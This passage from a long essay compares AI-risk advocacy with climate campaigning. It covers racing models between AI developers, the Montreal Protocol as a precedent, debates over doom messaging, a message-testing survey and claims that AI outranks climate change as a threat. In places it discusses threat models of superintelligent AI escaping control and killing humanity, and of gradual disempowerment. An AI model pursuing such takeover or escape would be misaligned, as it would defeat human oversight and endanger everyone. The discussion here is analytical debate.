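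Amodei seems partly to agree. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had by then started work with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

He also argues that some restraint is in a company's own interest. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. In the game, the reputation a company earns adds to b, which may then exceed c if c is small. This is plausible for publishing a risk report, but it is harder to believe that happier recruits would make up for releasing a model a year late.

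### When the winner gains by going first

In the public-goods game, one player's restraint always does some good. That is nearly true of emissions, since a country that closes a coal plant slows warming a little even if its neighbours do nothing. But an AI company that slows down in a race may just let a less careful rival win.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much each team minds losing. At 0, a team is as content with a rival's safe victory as with its own,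 while at 1 it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The team behind can overtake only by being more than 0.2 less careful than the leader. With enmity at 1 it will do this whenever it can, so the leader can afford a care level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. More generally, the most care the leader can afford is:

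lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its level of care to 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster drops to 50 per cent. If enmity is 0.2 or below, the leader can be fully careful.

Extra teams usually make this worse, because they tend to narrow the lead. If chance spreads the teams' capabilities evenly over some range, the gap between the top two averages a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Monitoring therefore doesn't always help. Evaluators who confirm that a rival is keeping its safety promises should reduce the danger, but news that the rival is three weeks behind could increase it.

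The model assumes one prize and one round, but real companies have released dozens of AI models without anyone winning for good. As long as the competition continues, they can reward and punish each other as in the repeated game. But a company that expects this round to be the last has no reason to fear retaliation in the next. Talk of a decisive victory therefore makes cooperation harder, whether or not it is true, and politicians have talked this way. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered Amodei's essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out.

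Amodei also does not want China to take the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft. In the race model, a longer lead gives American companies room to be careful, but the restrictions may also increase enmity, and the model does not determine which effect is larger.

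Climate history offers some encouragement. *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that many campaigners long regarded China as a wrecker. It refused binding targets for years and contributed to the failure of the Copenhagen summit, yet it now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. The essay warns against writing off such a country early. However, China profits from selling panels, whereas no government has yet found a way to profit from building AI more slowly. Washington and Beijing did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a modest step, but the kind that repeated dealings start from.

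### How few developers there are

The United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the UN panel's count of leading AI supercomputers, so two governments could regulate most of it with their own laws. The figure covers only known machines, and a company can rent computers in another country, so it is an imperfect guide to who trains which models. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the best ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Alberto thinks just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier and the rest will struggle to catch up.

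*Notes from the other existential risk* counts "a handful of frontier labs and a dozen or two states that matter". Its climate campaigner suggests that this might make AI more tractable than climate change, "at least for now". That could change, because the number of capable developers may not stay small. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, a research organization, who warn that controlling which AI systems people build becomes less feasible as developers multiply. They want societies to prepare for harmful uses as well.

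Open-weight models are the main reason to expect this. Their developers publish them for anyone to download, run and alter, and cannot take them back. In October 2025, the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the leading companies stopped for six months and the open developers kept their pace, the open models would catch up halfway through and then move ahead.

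That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because some followers depend on the leaders. They can train their own models on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but denies ever wanting to ban open-weight models. Training an open model near the frontier also takes a lot of money and chips, so few companies do it so far. Open weights let far more people remove a model's safeguards than build its successor. An agreement among developers would still cover most new training, but it would do little about models already released.

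Governments may also find it hard to inspect AI companies, even though there are few of them. The Standard's summary of the UN panel's July report says that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. In the game of five, everyone sees the effect of a cheat's choice in their own results, but the effects of skipping an AI safety test may not appear until much later, or at all.

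### Climate change has a short list too

The contrast between a few developers and billions of emitters also oversimplifies the climate problem. According to the European Commission's emissions database, China, the United States, India, the European Union, Russia and Brazil produced about 63 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2023. Deep cuts by those six would achieve most of the necessary reduction, whatever other governments did.

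Fossil fuel and cement producers are also few. Heede (2014), in *Tracing Anthropogenic Carbon Dioxide and Methane Emissions to Fossil Fuel and Cement Producers*, linked 63 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since the mid-nineteenth century to 90 companies and state enterprises. Most of those emissions came from customers who burned the fuel, so the figure does not show that the 90 producers could have stopped warming. If one oil company had closed, its rivals would have sold more. AI companies make the same argument when they say they cannot slow down alone. A few producers can control a harm only if they act together or a government forces them to.

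This happened with the ozone layer. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. A few companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. DuPont resisted regulation at first but began supporting international limits in 1986. The next year governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited production and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Richer members later paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. Every country has since joined, and they have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls.

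For advocates who want a hopeful environmental precedent for AI, the Montreal Protocol is a better choice than the Paris Agreement. It dealt with a similar number of producers, and a restriction on chips could serve the same purpose as its trade measures. But the ozone negotiators could name the chemicals they wanted to ban, and manufacturers such as DuPont were developing substitutes they expected to sell. An AI treaty would have to define a dangerous level of capability before anyone has built it, and no developer can offer a harmless product that does the same job as the most powerful model.

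Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves traces in the air. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Measuring stations thousands of kilometres away had detected a violation that nobody had reported, and the emissions then fell sharply. Although a very large data centre is hard to hide, no instrument can detect from a distance that a company is training a forbidden model, which is why so much of the 2026 debate about AI is about inspectors.

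### "We are all responsible"

Climate campaigns have often asked people to think about their own emissions, and oil companies encouraged this. In the mid-2000s, BP ran advertisements about the "carbon footprint" and offered the public a calculator to estimate theirs. *Rhetoric and Frame Analysis of ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) found that ExxonMobil's public statements emphasized consumers' demand for energy and drew attention away from the company's role in supplying it.

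The message is still partly true. Flying less or insulating a house reduces emissions slightly, and the reductions add up. But these small steps can also distract people from larger measures. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found in six experiments that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a mild nudge towards green energy. Telling people how little the nudge would achieve could remove the effect.

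"We are all responsible" fits the training of AI models much less well than it fits climate change. The Standard reports that over a billion people now use conversational AI each week, but hardly any of them can influence whether a company tests its next model properly. A person who gives up a chatbot saves a little electricity and costs its maker a little revenue. A large boycott might worry investors, but that is an indirect way to influence a decision made by a small group of people. A listener who applies the climate lesson to AI may feel guilty about using it and never think to ask what the companies have promised or who checks that they keep those promises.

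Speakers can give this impression without mentioning guilt. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* lists as one similarity that "many parties are contributing to the problem". The essay also calls for government action, so it does not blame the public. But far more parties contribute to emissions through rice farming, cement and air travel than build frontier models, and a reader new to AI has no way to know that. Naming the parties avoids the problem. A speaker who says "Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, and no law makes them do it" gives voters something specific to ask for, which "we all need to act on AI" does not.

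Shared responsibility fits gradual disempowerment better. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that responsibility for systemic risks, which arise as AI spreads through the economy and society, "becomes diffuse across many actors". For example, a shop owner who replaces a cashier with AI didn't help train the model, but she makes the economy depend slightly less on people.

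## Climate doomism and AI doom messaging

Voters who know which AI companies to question may still do nothing if they think disaster is certain. Some climate scientists believe that frightening coverage of warming has encouraged this fatalism, which they call doomism. Others reply that most people have never been worried enough. People who warn about AI are now having a similar argument, with less evidence.

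### The dispute over "The Uninhabitable Earth"

In July 2017, New York magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the worst that climate change might do, including lethal heat, famine and war. His main claim, quoted in Physics Today, was that "absent a significant adjustment to how billions of humans conduct their lives", parts of the planet would probably become close to uninhabitable as soon as the end of this century. Within days the article was the most-read in the magazine's history, with more than 2.5 million readers according to Sierra Club's *Fear Factor*.

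Michael Mann, a climate scientist whom Wallace-Wells had interviewed but not quoted, objected almost at once. In a post that Common Dreams (2017) republished, he said the article exaggerated the near-term threat from frozen methane. The article also claimed that satellite data showed the world warming more than twice as fast as scientists had thought, but researchers had corrected one set of satellite readings that had shown too little warming, bringing it into line with the others.

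Mann's larger complaint was about what he called the "doomist framing", which he, Hassol and Toles explained in the Washington Post a few days later. Their extreme example was Guy McPherson, an ecologist who insisted that climate change would probably make humans extinct within ten years, but they saw a subtler version in Wallace-Wells's article. They argued that doomism leads to the same inaction as denial, because there is no more reason to cut emissions if warming is beyond anyone's control than if it is a hoax. They also wrote that "fear does not motivate" and often makes people disengage, whereas worry, interest and hope motivate people best.

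David Roberts defended Wallace-Wells's article in Vox. He found one clear error and one close call among Mann's criticisms, and estimated that these made up about 2% of the article's factual claims. His estimate was generous to the article, because 17 scientists who discussed it on the fact-checking site Climate Feedback listed further inaccuracies. Wallace-Wells apologized for the errors but not the tone. According to The Outline, he wrote that "alarmism is called for because I am alarmed".

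Roberts's better argument was that far more people worry too little about climate change than too much. Wallace-Wells told the Sierra Club's writer that people treat the middle forecast, about 2 to 2.5 degrees of warming, as the worst case, although half of all possible outcomes are worse. Correcting that mistake is a good reason to describe those outcomes, whether or not doing so motivates anyone.

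Wallace-Wells (2019), in *Time to Panic*, later argued that complacency is a much bigger political problem than fatalism. He cited a poll in which most Americans would not pay even $10 a month to address global warming, and considered it obvious that they thought the payment wasn't necessary yet, rather than that it was too late. He is probably right that few of them had given up, but people can also refuse because they are short of money or don't trust whoever would spend it.

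### Great, near and unstoppable

A frightening article can make three separate claims: that the danger is great, that it is near, and that nobody can stop it. Only the third is a reason to give up, since the first two are reasons to act quickly if people can still prevent the danger.

McPherson made all three claims. Wallace-Wells made the first two and said that the outcome depended on what people did, but he sometimes stated this condition in a way that a hurried reader might well forget. Futurism's *Alarmism Will Not Help Us in the Fight Against Climate Change* quotes a passage in which he says that all his scenarios are unlikely to come fully true, because the damage along the way will shake people out of their complacency, but then calls the same scenarios "our schedule". He was clearer in 2019, when he wrote that the world had probably lost its chance to stay below two degrees of warming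 but could still avoid three.

Mann agreed that the danger was serious and that people had to act boldly and soon. He objected to the exaggerated facts and the impression of hopelessness, so he and Wallace-Wells disagreed less than it seemed. Wallace-Wells had not told anyone to give up, but Mann was right that a reader could take that message from his writing.

The activist Greta Thunberg left less room for this misunderstanding. In a speech quoted by Grist, she told adults, "I want you to panic", and soon added, "And then I want you to act."

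### What fear does in experiments

Mann's claim that fear does not motivate has some support. In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) reported two studies, one of images of climate change and one of icons, meaning things that stand for the problem in people's minds. Frightening representations were good at attracting attention but generally poor at making people feel personally engaged. Unthreatening ones that connected with everyday emotions and concerns tended to work better.

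Fear appeals look more effective in health research. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people, mostly in studies of health risks. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, and the effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do. The study found no circumstances in which fear backfired. *Fear Factor* similarly argues that campaigns against drunk driving mostly fail when they scare people without giving them specific ways to protect themselves. Nobody can avoid climate change alone the way a driver can avoid drunk driving by calling a taxi, so the health results may overstate how well fear works in climate campaigns.

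The largest climate experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention aimed to produce negative emotions. Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media. They could then do up to eight pages of a dull number-searching task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished.

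The negative-emotion intervention increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent compared with the control group, more than any other intervention. But it also appeared to reduce tree planting. Fear may therefore encourage quick actions while discouraging those that take more effort.

The interventions that reduced planting were also the longest, so participants may simply have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for this, five of the 11 interventions increased planting, but the negative-emotion one did not, and some of the harmful effects remained. An appeal to work together also seemed to reduce planting, as did writing a letter to someone in a future generation, even though the letter had raised support for climate policy more than any other intervention. These results are too mixed to be summarized as showing that fear motivates people or that it does not.

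Participants' belief in climate change was already high at the start, averaging about 86 out of 100, and the benefits were largely limited to non-sceptics. A frightening message may therefore do more to get believers talking than to persuade anyone new.

None of these experiments tested the claim that Mann considered most harmful, because none was designed to compare a preventable disaster with an unavoidable one. Hopelessness may plausibly reduce effort, and *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, reports that constant doomsday messages led to "a lot of denial and helplessness". But that is one campaigner's judgement, and people who already felt helpless may have noticed the gloomy messages more.

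### Who says that AI is unstoppable

The best-known recent warning about AI is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in September 2025. They argue that developers using anything like present methods cannot control what a superintelligent system will want, and that such a system would kill everyone in pursuit of its own goals. They are far more confident about this outcome than about its date. The title is as frightening as any climate headline, but it predicts extinction only if someone builds such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop the work, which implies that they think it can still be stopped.

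The book became a bestseller and divided reviewers. The Guardian's reviewer praised its clarity. Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, thought the authors had failed to make a scientific case and that talk of doom serves the industry they oppose. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, did not think their arguments justified their confidence. These critics mainly disputed how great the danger was, whereas Mann had accepted that climate change was a serious danger and worried about hopelessness.

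Yudkowsky had earlier come much closer to doomism. In an essay posted around April Fools' Day in 2022, he described survival as unattainable and proposed that people work to let humanity "die with dignity". But even he did not treat hopelessness as a reason to stop working on the problem.

The resignation warnings of 2026 also differ. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, claimed in early September that the people building AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This describes the danger as great and near, but "could" implies that it might still be prevented. A research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July said it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication. That warning is much closer to the third claim, though "might" makes it less certain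 than McPherson's.

On 21 September, members of the UN's AI panel responded at an event in New York. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that scientists should invest in finding out what they do and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". This is sound advice about research, but it doesn't address Coxon's claim about what developers believe. Barral could have said whether the claim was true of her colleagues. Her call for less fear should also be read knowing that her employer builds the systems in question.

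Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the panel, complained that people have long talked about AI risk as if either everything is going to die or "it doesn't really matter". She wanted a more nuanced discussion that does not become an ideology.

Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, wanted people to separate what scientists know from their extrapolations, which remain in dispute. He warned that if one side shouts, "someone else can also shout very loudly". President Trump had done roughly that a week earlier with his "hoax" posts.

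Bengio was not saying the danger is small, since he spoke on the day the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. A drawback of his approach is that careful statements about uncertainty attract less attention. The panel members were themselves answering a reporter's question about warnings such as Coxon's.

| Speaker | Is the danger great? | Is it near? | Can people still stop it? |
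|---|---|---|---|
| McPherson | Yes, extinction | Yes, within about ten years | No |
| Wallace-Wells (2017) | Yes, parts of the Earth nearly uninhabitable | As soon as the end of the century | Yes, though the article can leave another impression |
| Mann | Yes, though less than the article claimed | People must act now | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Yes, extinction | Possibly; they give no firm date | Yes, if governments halt the work |
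| Coxon | Yes, possible extinction | Yes, perhaps by the end of the decade | His quoted words leave it open |
| The former Google DeepMind engineer | Yes, extinction | No date quoted | Perhaps not |
| Bengio | Possibly very great, but experts disagree | Some warning signs have appeared | Yes, or the discussion he wants would be pointless |

Reporters who call all these people "doomers" hide the difference that matters most to a listener deciding whether to act. The label suits the former Google DeepMind engineer best. If a deadline such as Coxon's passes without disaster, people may also treat the warning as refuted, a risk familiar from the 1.5°C target.

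### Eighteen messages about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI people find most persuasive. The online survey of 1,063 Americans, held on 20 and 21 October 2025, used 18 short messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

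This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call every message important. A score near zero means people picked a message as best about as often as worst. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so chance differences in who saw which messages should matter little.

Messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk lowest, with children also near the top. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The messages about children scored the most consistently, which suggests that an advocate can use that theme without finding exactly the right words.

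Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They apply the first to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they expect to catch people's attention and then provoke them into dismissing it. They concede that they have no direct evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to AI risk.

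Their own results count somewhat against the first explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, even though such weapons could kill millions. In focus groups, people talking about children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. These people were evidently willing to think about death when they could picture how it happened. The third explanation, that an AI takeover is hard to relate to, fits better. If it is right, the break-in at Hugging Face nine months after the survey may have made loss of control easier to picture, so the test would be worth repeating.

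### How far to trust the result

Because respondents had to choose a best and a worst message each time, the ranking does not show how much any message moves people. The lowest-scoring theme might still persuade many people, and the highest might persuade few. Nobody in the test signed a petition, and there was no control group. Each theme also had only three messages, so one could shift the average considerably. Without one mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, that theme's average would have risen to zero. Better-written messages about extinction might also have raised that theme's score.

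People in the focus groups cared deeply about losing work to AI, but they seldom connected it with politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message about job loss can therefore test better than other messages and still lead few people to call Congress.

The researchers also have an interest in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public on AI risk; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper recommends public campaigns that such organizations could help run. But the researchers say that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act. They were not looking for a reason to dismiss extinction, which makes its low score a little more credible.

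*Notes from the other existential risk* reports similar results from an Anthropic survey, in which job loss was the most common worry, at 64 per cent of respondents, and rogue, misaligned AI was the least common, at 27 per cent. When pollsters ask directly about losing control of AI, around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. Many people seem to regard it as a real danger, but not the one they think about first.

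In June 2025, as part of Trippenbach and colleagues' wider research, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and sorted them into 20 groups by their attitudes. One group, the "World Guardians", worries more than average about climate change, votes and signs petitions, and is the most likely to want more regulation of AI. Its members expect AI to worsen existing problems, especially climate change. They might accept a comparison between AI and climate change, but they are already among the easiest people to mobilize.

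### From children's safety to catastrophe

Advocates who start with jobs and children need a way to connect those concerns to catastrophic AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that laws prompted by suicides linked to chatbots could require safety tests before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection, which would also help guard against a loss of control over AI. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security came to be grouped as "the environment", though they offer the comparison only as a guide.

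The Clean Air Act is a more exact example from American climate policy. Congress passed it in 1970 mainly to reduce pollution such as smog. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the act also covered greenhouse gases, which gave the government a power over emissions that Congress had never agreed to create for the climate. Opponents have fought that use of the act ever since, partly because Congress did not write it with warming in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues recognize a similar weakness in their plan. Politicians could respond to the suicides with age limits for chatbots and consider the matter closed.

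### Whether to soften a true warning

Some people reject choosing warnings by how well they test. Naked Capitalism's *Telling the Climate Truth* (2017) argues that advocates should tell people the whole frightening truth without trying to manage their feelings in advance. Roberts gave up guessing how audiences would react, because laboratory tests measure individuals over a short time, while opinion about climate change spreads through groups over years. He thought some fear and paralysis might have to come before a collective breakthrough. He offered no evidence for that, but the message test cannot rule it out for AI either.

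The argument is strongest for speakers who think AI will probably kill everyone. If they talk only about jobs, their listeners will ask for retraining and unemployment pay, which do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Listeners may also feel used when they learn what the speakers were really worried about. A legislator who backed a children's safety bill might then distrust the next bill from the same people.

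But an advocate can choose where to begin without hiding the rest. A doctor shouldn't change a diagnosis because patients dislike it, but can still think about how to explain it. An advocate could say that companies released chatbots before anyone had tested them properly, that those chatbots harmed children, and that the same companies are now building systems they may be unable to control. Both claims would concern the same failure, and neither would be a pretext for the other. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test a combined message like this, which would be an obvious next experiment.

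### Why climate fatalism may not carry over

Climate fatalism is persuasive partly because some of it is true. The planet has already warmed by more than a degree, and delay has made every target harder to reach. Wallace-Wells, citing figures from the Global Carbon Project, wrote that countries could have stayed safely below two degrees by cutting emissions about 2 per cent a year from 2000. By 2019 they needed cuts of about 5 per cent a year, and another decade of delay would raise that to about 9 per cent. It is too late to prevent climate change altogether, and people can wrongly conclude from this that it is too late to do anything useful.

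An AI takeover has not begun in this sense. If nobody builds a system capable of one, there will be no harm from it, however many years people have wasted. The former Google DeepMind engineer's "too late" is therefore mainly a prediction that people will not stop in time, or will not learn to control what they build. Such a prediction can become more likely to come true if enough engineers and politicians believe it.

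This difference can also make fatalism about AI worse. Climate campaigners can tell a discouraged supporter that every fraction of a degree matters, but preventing extinction allows no such partial success. Someone who gives up on preventing it has little left to work on except preventing slower harms such as gradual disempowerment. AI companies express a kind of fatalism too when they say a rival will build the technology if they don't. An engineer who believes this can keep building it while fully accepting the warnings about its dangers.

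Audiences may also be tired of hearing about the end of the world. An October 2026 opinion piece in The Jakarta Post complains that people have moved quickly from "catastrophizing about the climate apocalypse" to predicting how AI will ravage society, and claims that such despair has never produced a good outcome. That last claim is too strong, since fear of nuclear war helped bring about arms control. But people who remember the climate warnings may reasonably wonder what became of them. *The Incredible Disappearing Doomsday* (Harper's, 2023) describes how environmental reporting turned towards optimism around 2022.

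Part of the reason is that some of the worst forecasts became less likely. *Notes from the other existential risk* credits much of this to China's expansion of clean energy. A warning that helps prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm afterwards. This would be even truer of AI, because if developers stopped in time there would be no damage to point to. Conservative broadcasters already cite old climate predictions as a reason to ignore new ones about AI. Advocates who bring up climate change should be ready to explain which of those predictions were wrong and which ones people acted on.

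## Is AI a greater threat than climate change?

Some people who warn about AI claim that it is a greater threat than climate change. Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known source for this claim, but his actual statement was more careful.

### What Hinton said

Reuters interviewed Hinton on 5 May 2023, just after he left Google, and the South China Morning Post ran the text as *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’*. Hinton said he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", which he also called a huge risk, but he thought AI "might end up being more urgent". He explained that it was easy to recommend what to do about the climate, since "you just stop burning carbon" and eventually things will be okay, but for AI it was "not at all clear what you should do".

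"More urgent" means people need to start sooner, which doesn't imply that the eventual damage will be greater. A homeowner may fix a leaking pipe before subsidence, even though the subsidence could cost far more. The South China Morning Post kept Hinton's words in its headline. Three days after the interview, Daniel (2023) changed "more urgent" to "bigger" in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. He also wrote that even climate change "doesn't compare to A.I.", directly above the quotation in which Hinton declines to devalue climate change. The 2023 statement on extinction avoided this problem by leaving climate change out of its examples.

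Hinton's claim that climate change has a clearer remedy than AI needs qualifying. If people stopped burning carbon, the temperature would roughly stop rising, but it would stay high for centuries. It is also just as easy to recommend that companies stop building advanced AI. Daniel reports that Hinton rejected even a pause as "utterly unrealistic", partly because China wouldn't join in, but nobody has persuaded the world to stop burning carbon either. The contrast is stronger when applied to substitutes. Solar panels can replace a coal plant and supply the same electricity, but nobody yet knows how to get everything people want from very powerful AI without the danger.

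### The dispute in autumn 2026

The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) repeated the claim in September with less caution. It argues that climate scientists have never put the chance of human extinction by 2040 as high as a quarter. That is true, but the AI figure in the comparison is Dario Amodei's 25 per cent, which is his estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly", not of human extinction.

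In *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, newsletter writer Hopkins (2026) says that his statement the previous weekend that AI was a bigger priority than climate change was too broad. He meant that AI is developing faster than laws and institutions can adapt. He writes that people who argue about which threat is bigger are focusing on magnitude, when the real difference is time.

The journalist Chico Harlan put the question to people on both sides during the UN's annual meeting. His New York Times article appeared in Malaysia's The Star as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) and in Arabic as *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟*. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher, told him that AI is the greater existential threat. Leah Stokes, who teaches environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had complained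 a week earlier that AI was taking up all the attention. She argued that climate change is not hypothetical because it is already killing people, and cited the summer's heatwaves in Europe and a disaster in Nepal.

Ord and Stokes could both be right, since he was talking about which danger is more likely to kill everyone and she about which one is killing people now.

Other writers agreed with Stokes without dismissing AI. In their climate newsletter for the Indian newspaper Mint, Bhattacharya and Bera call estimates of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of AI catastrophe unscientific, but say people should take such odds seriously. In their headline, they still rank climate change as the thing to fear more.

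In November, Hattiangadi and colleagues went further, arguing that a high probability of AI doom depends on companies soon building AGI, and that nobody can describe the steps from today's systems to AGI. Better code-writing models may not be enough, because progress could stall on hardware, data or some missing idea about how thinking works. They conclude that any rational estimate of the probability of doom must be minuscule. They see the race to build AGI as the greater danger, because its energy use could bring forward a climate tipping point.

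The bottlenecks they describe are a good reason to distrust confident dates for AGI. But if nobody knows how to build AGI, nobody knows how far away it is either, which supports a wide range of estimates rather than a probability close to zero. They also hold climate change to a looser standard, calling it an existential risk without setting out a route from warming to human extinction, while they want a precise route to AGI before they will take an AI catastrophe seriously.

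António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called climate change "the defining issue of our time" in 2018. In September 2026 he named three existential threats, which The Jakarta Post lists as climate change, unchecked AI and growing income inequality. Not choosing between AI and climate change keeps both audiences on his side, but it doesn't help governments decide what to do first. The word "existential" has also lost some of its meaning here, since few people would say that inequality could cause human extinction.

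### Five measures

People who rank the two threats are usually using one of five measures, often without naming it.

By most accounts, AI's worst outcome is worse than climate change's, because the feared result is extinction. The worst climate forecasts have become less likely. According to Harlan, policies and trends now point to 2.6°C of warming, whereas scientists once thought 4°C was possible. In May 2026, the journalist Andrew Revkin announced in his newsletter the end of RCP8.5, the very high emissions scenario that researchers had long used as their worst case (Revkin, 2026). *So, how's the climate doing?* (Roberts, 2026) describes a common view among educated people that 2 to 3°C will be "grim but manageable", but Roberts also keeps seeing headlines that the damage is arriving sooner than scientists expected. Retiring RCP8.5 means that such high emissions have become implausible,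 not that any given amount of warming is less harmful. Katherine Richardson, an earth scientist in Copenhagen, told Harlan that most human progress took place within a narrow range of temperatures, so nobody knows whether people could thrive at 2 or 3°C. She added that we might lose control of the warming, much as others say of AI.

Probability is harder to compare. Some climate damage is certain, while estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from near zero to near certainty. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends setting the percentages aside and examining the possible paths to disaster. This is consistent with its writers' careers, which they spent questioning apocalyptic claims about the environment. The essay also accepts that AI can do terrible damage without any will of its own, which is a more useful starting point for a government than arguing over whether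 the chance is 5 or 15 per cent.

Forecast dates seem to favour dealing with AI first, but the harm from AGI or a climate tipping point may not be immediate. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* compares forecasts for AGI with the earliest dates for several tipping points, and argues that AI is at least as dangerous and likely to come much faster. However, AGI could arrive without a disaster, and an ice sheet that passes its tipping point may take thousands of years to melt. Even Vote Climate One's *A runaway AI tech crisis forecasts a grim future for humans* (2026), from an Australian site that campaigns on climate, now expects AI to determine humanity's future within five years, though little evidence supports that forecast.

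Climate change has already done far more harm than AI. Truthdig's *Big Tech Joins Big Oil in Ruining Summer* reports at least 1,300 deaths in a single European heatwave in 2026. Floods are harder to attribute to climate change. India Today NE's *The Machine That Heats the World It Promises to Save* reports that the Assam floods in July killed more than 100 people and displaced some 700,000, but it also blames mining and deforestation. AI has killed people too. The Spectator Australia describes a Russian drone that chose its own final target at a Ukrainian petrol station and killed three civilians. The drone was doing what its operators had sent it to do, so this isn't an example of AI escaping control.

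The last measure, Hinton's, is whether anyone knows the remedy. Hopkins calls climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge, and thinks only one responds to pressure. Forlini (2026) similarly complains in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Jacob Coxon's resignation warning didn't say what people are supposed to do. A missing remedy makes a threat more frightening, but it could be a reason to spend either more or less on it. Spending on solar panels has a predictable result, while spending on AI safety research might find the remedy or achieve nothing.

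Where an extra dollar or hour should go also depends on how much others are already doing. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) contrasts the forty years of institutions and hundreds of billions of dollars devoted to climate change with the little that exists for AI. This is a good argument for giving AI more attention than it gets, even if climate change is the greater threat.

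### How the ranking reverses

The Spectator Australia gives a figure for each threat. The World Health Organization estimates that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, from AI at 5 per cent.

Over 20 years, the climate figure comes to:

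250,000 × 20 = 5 million deaths

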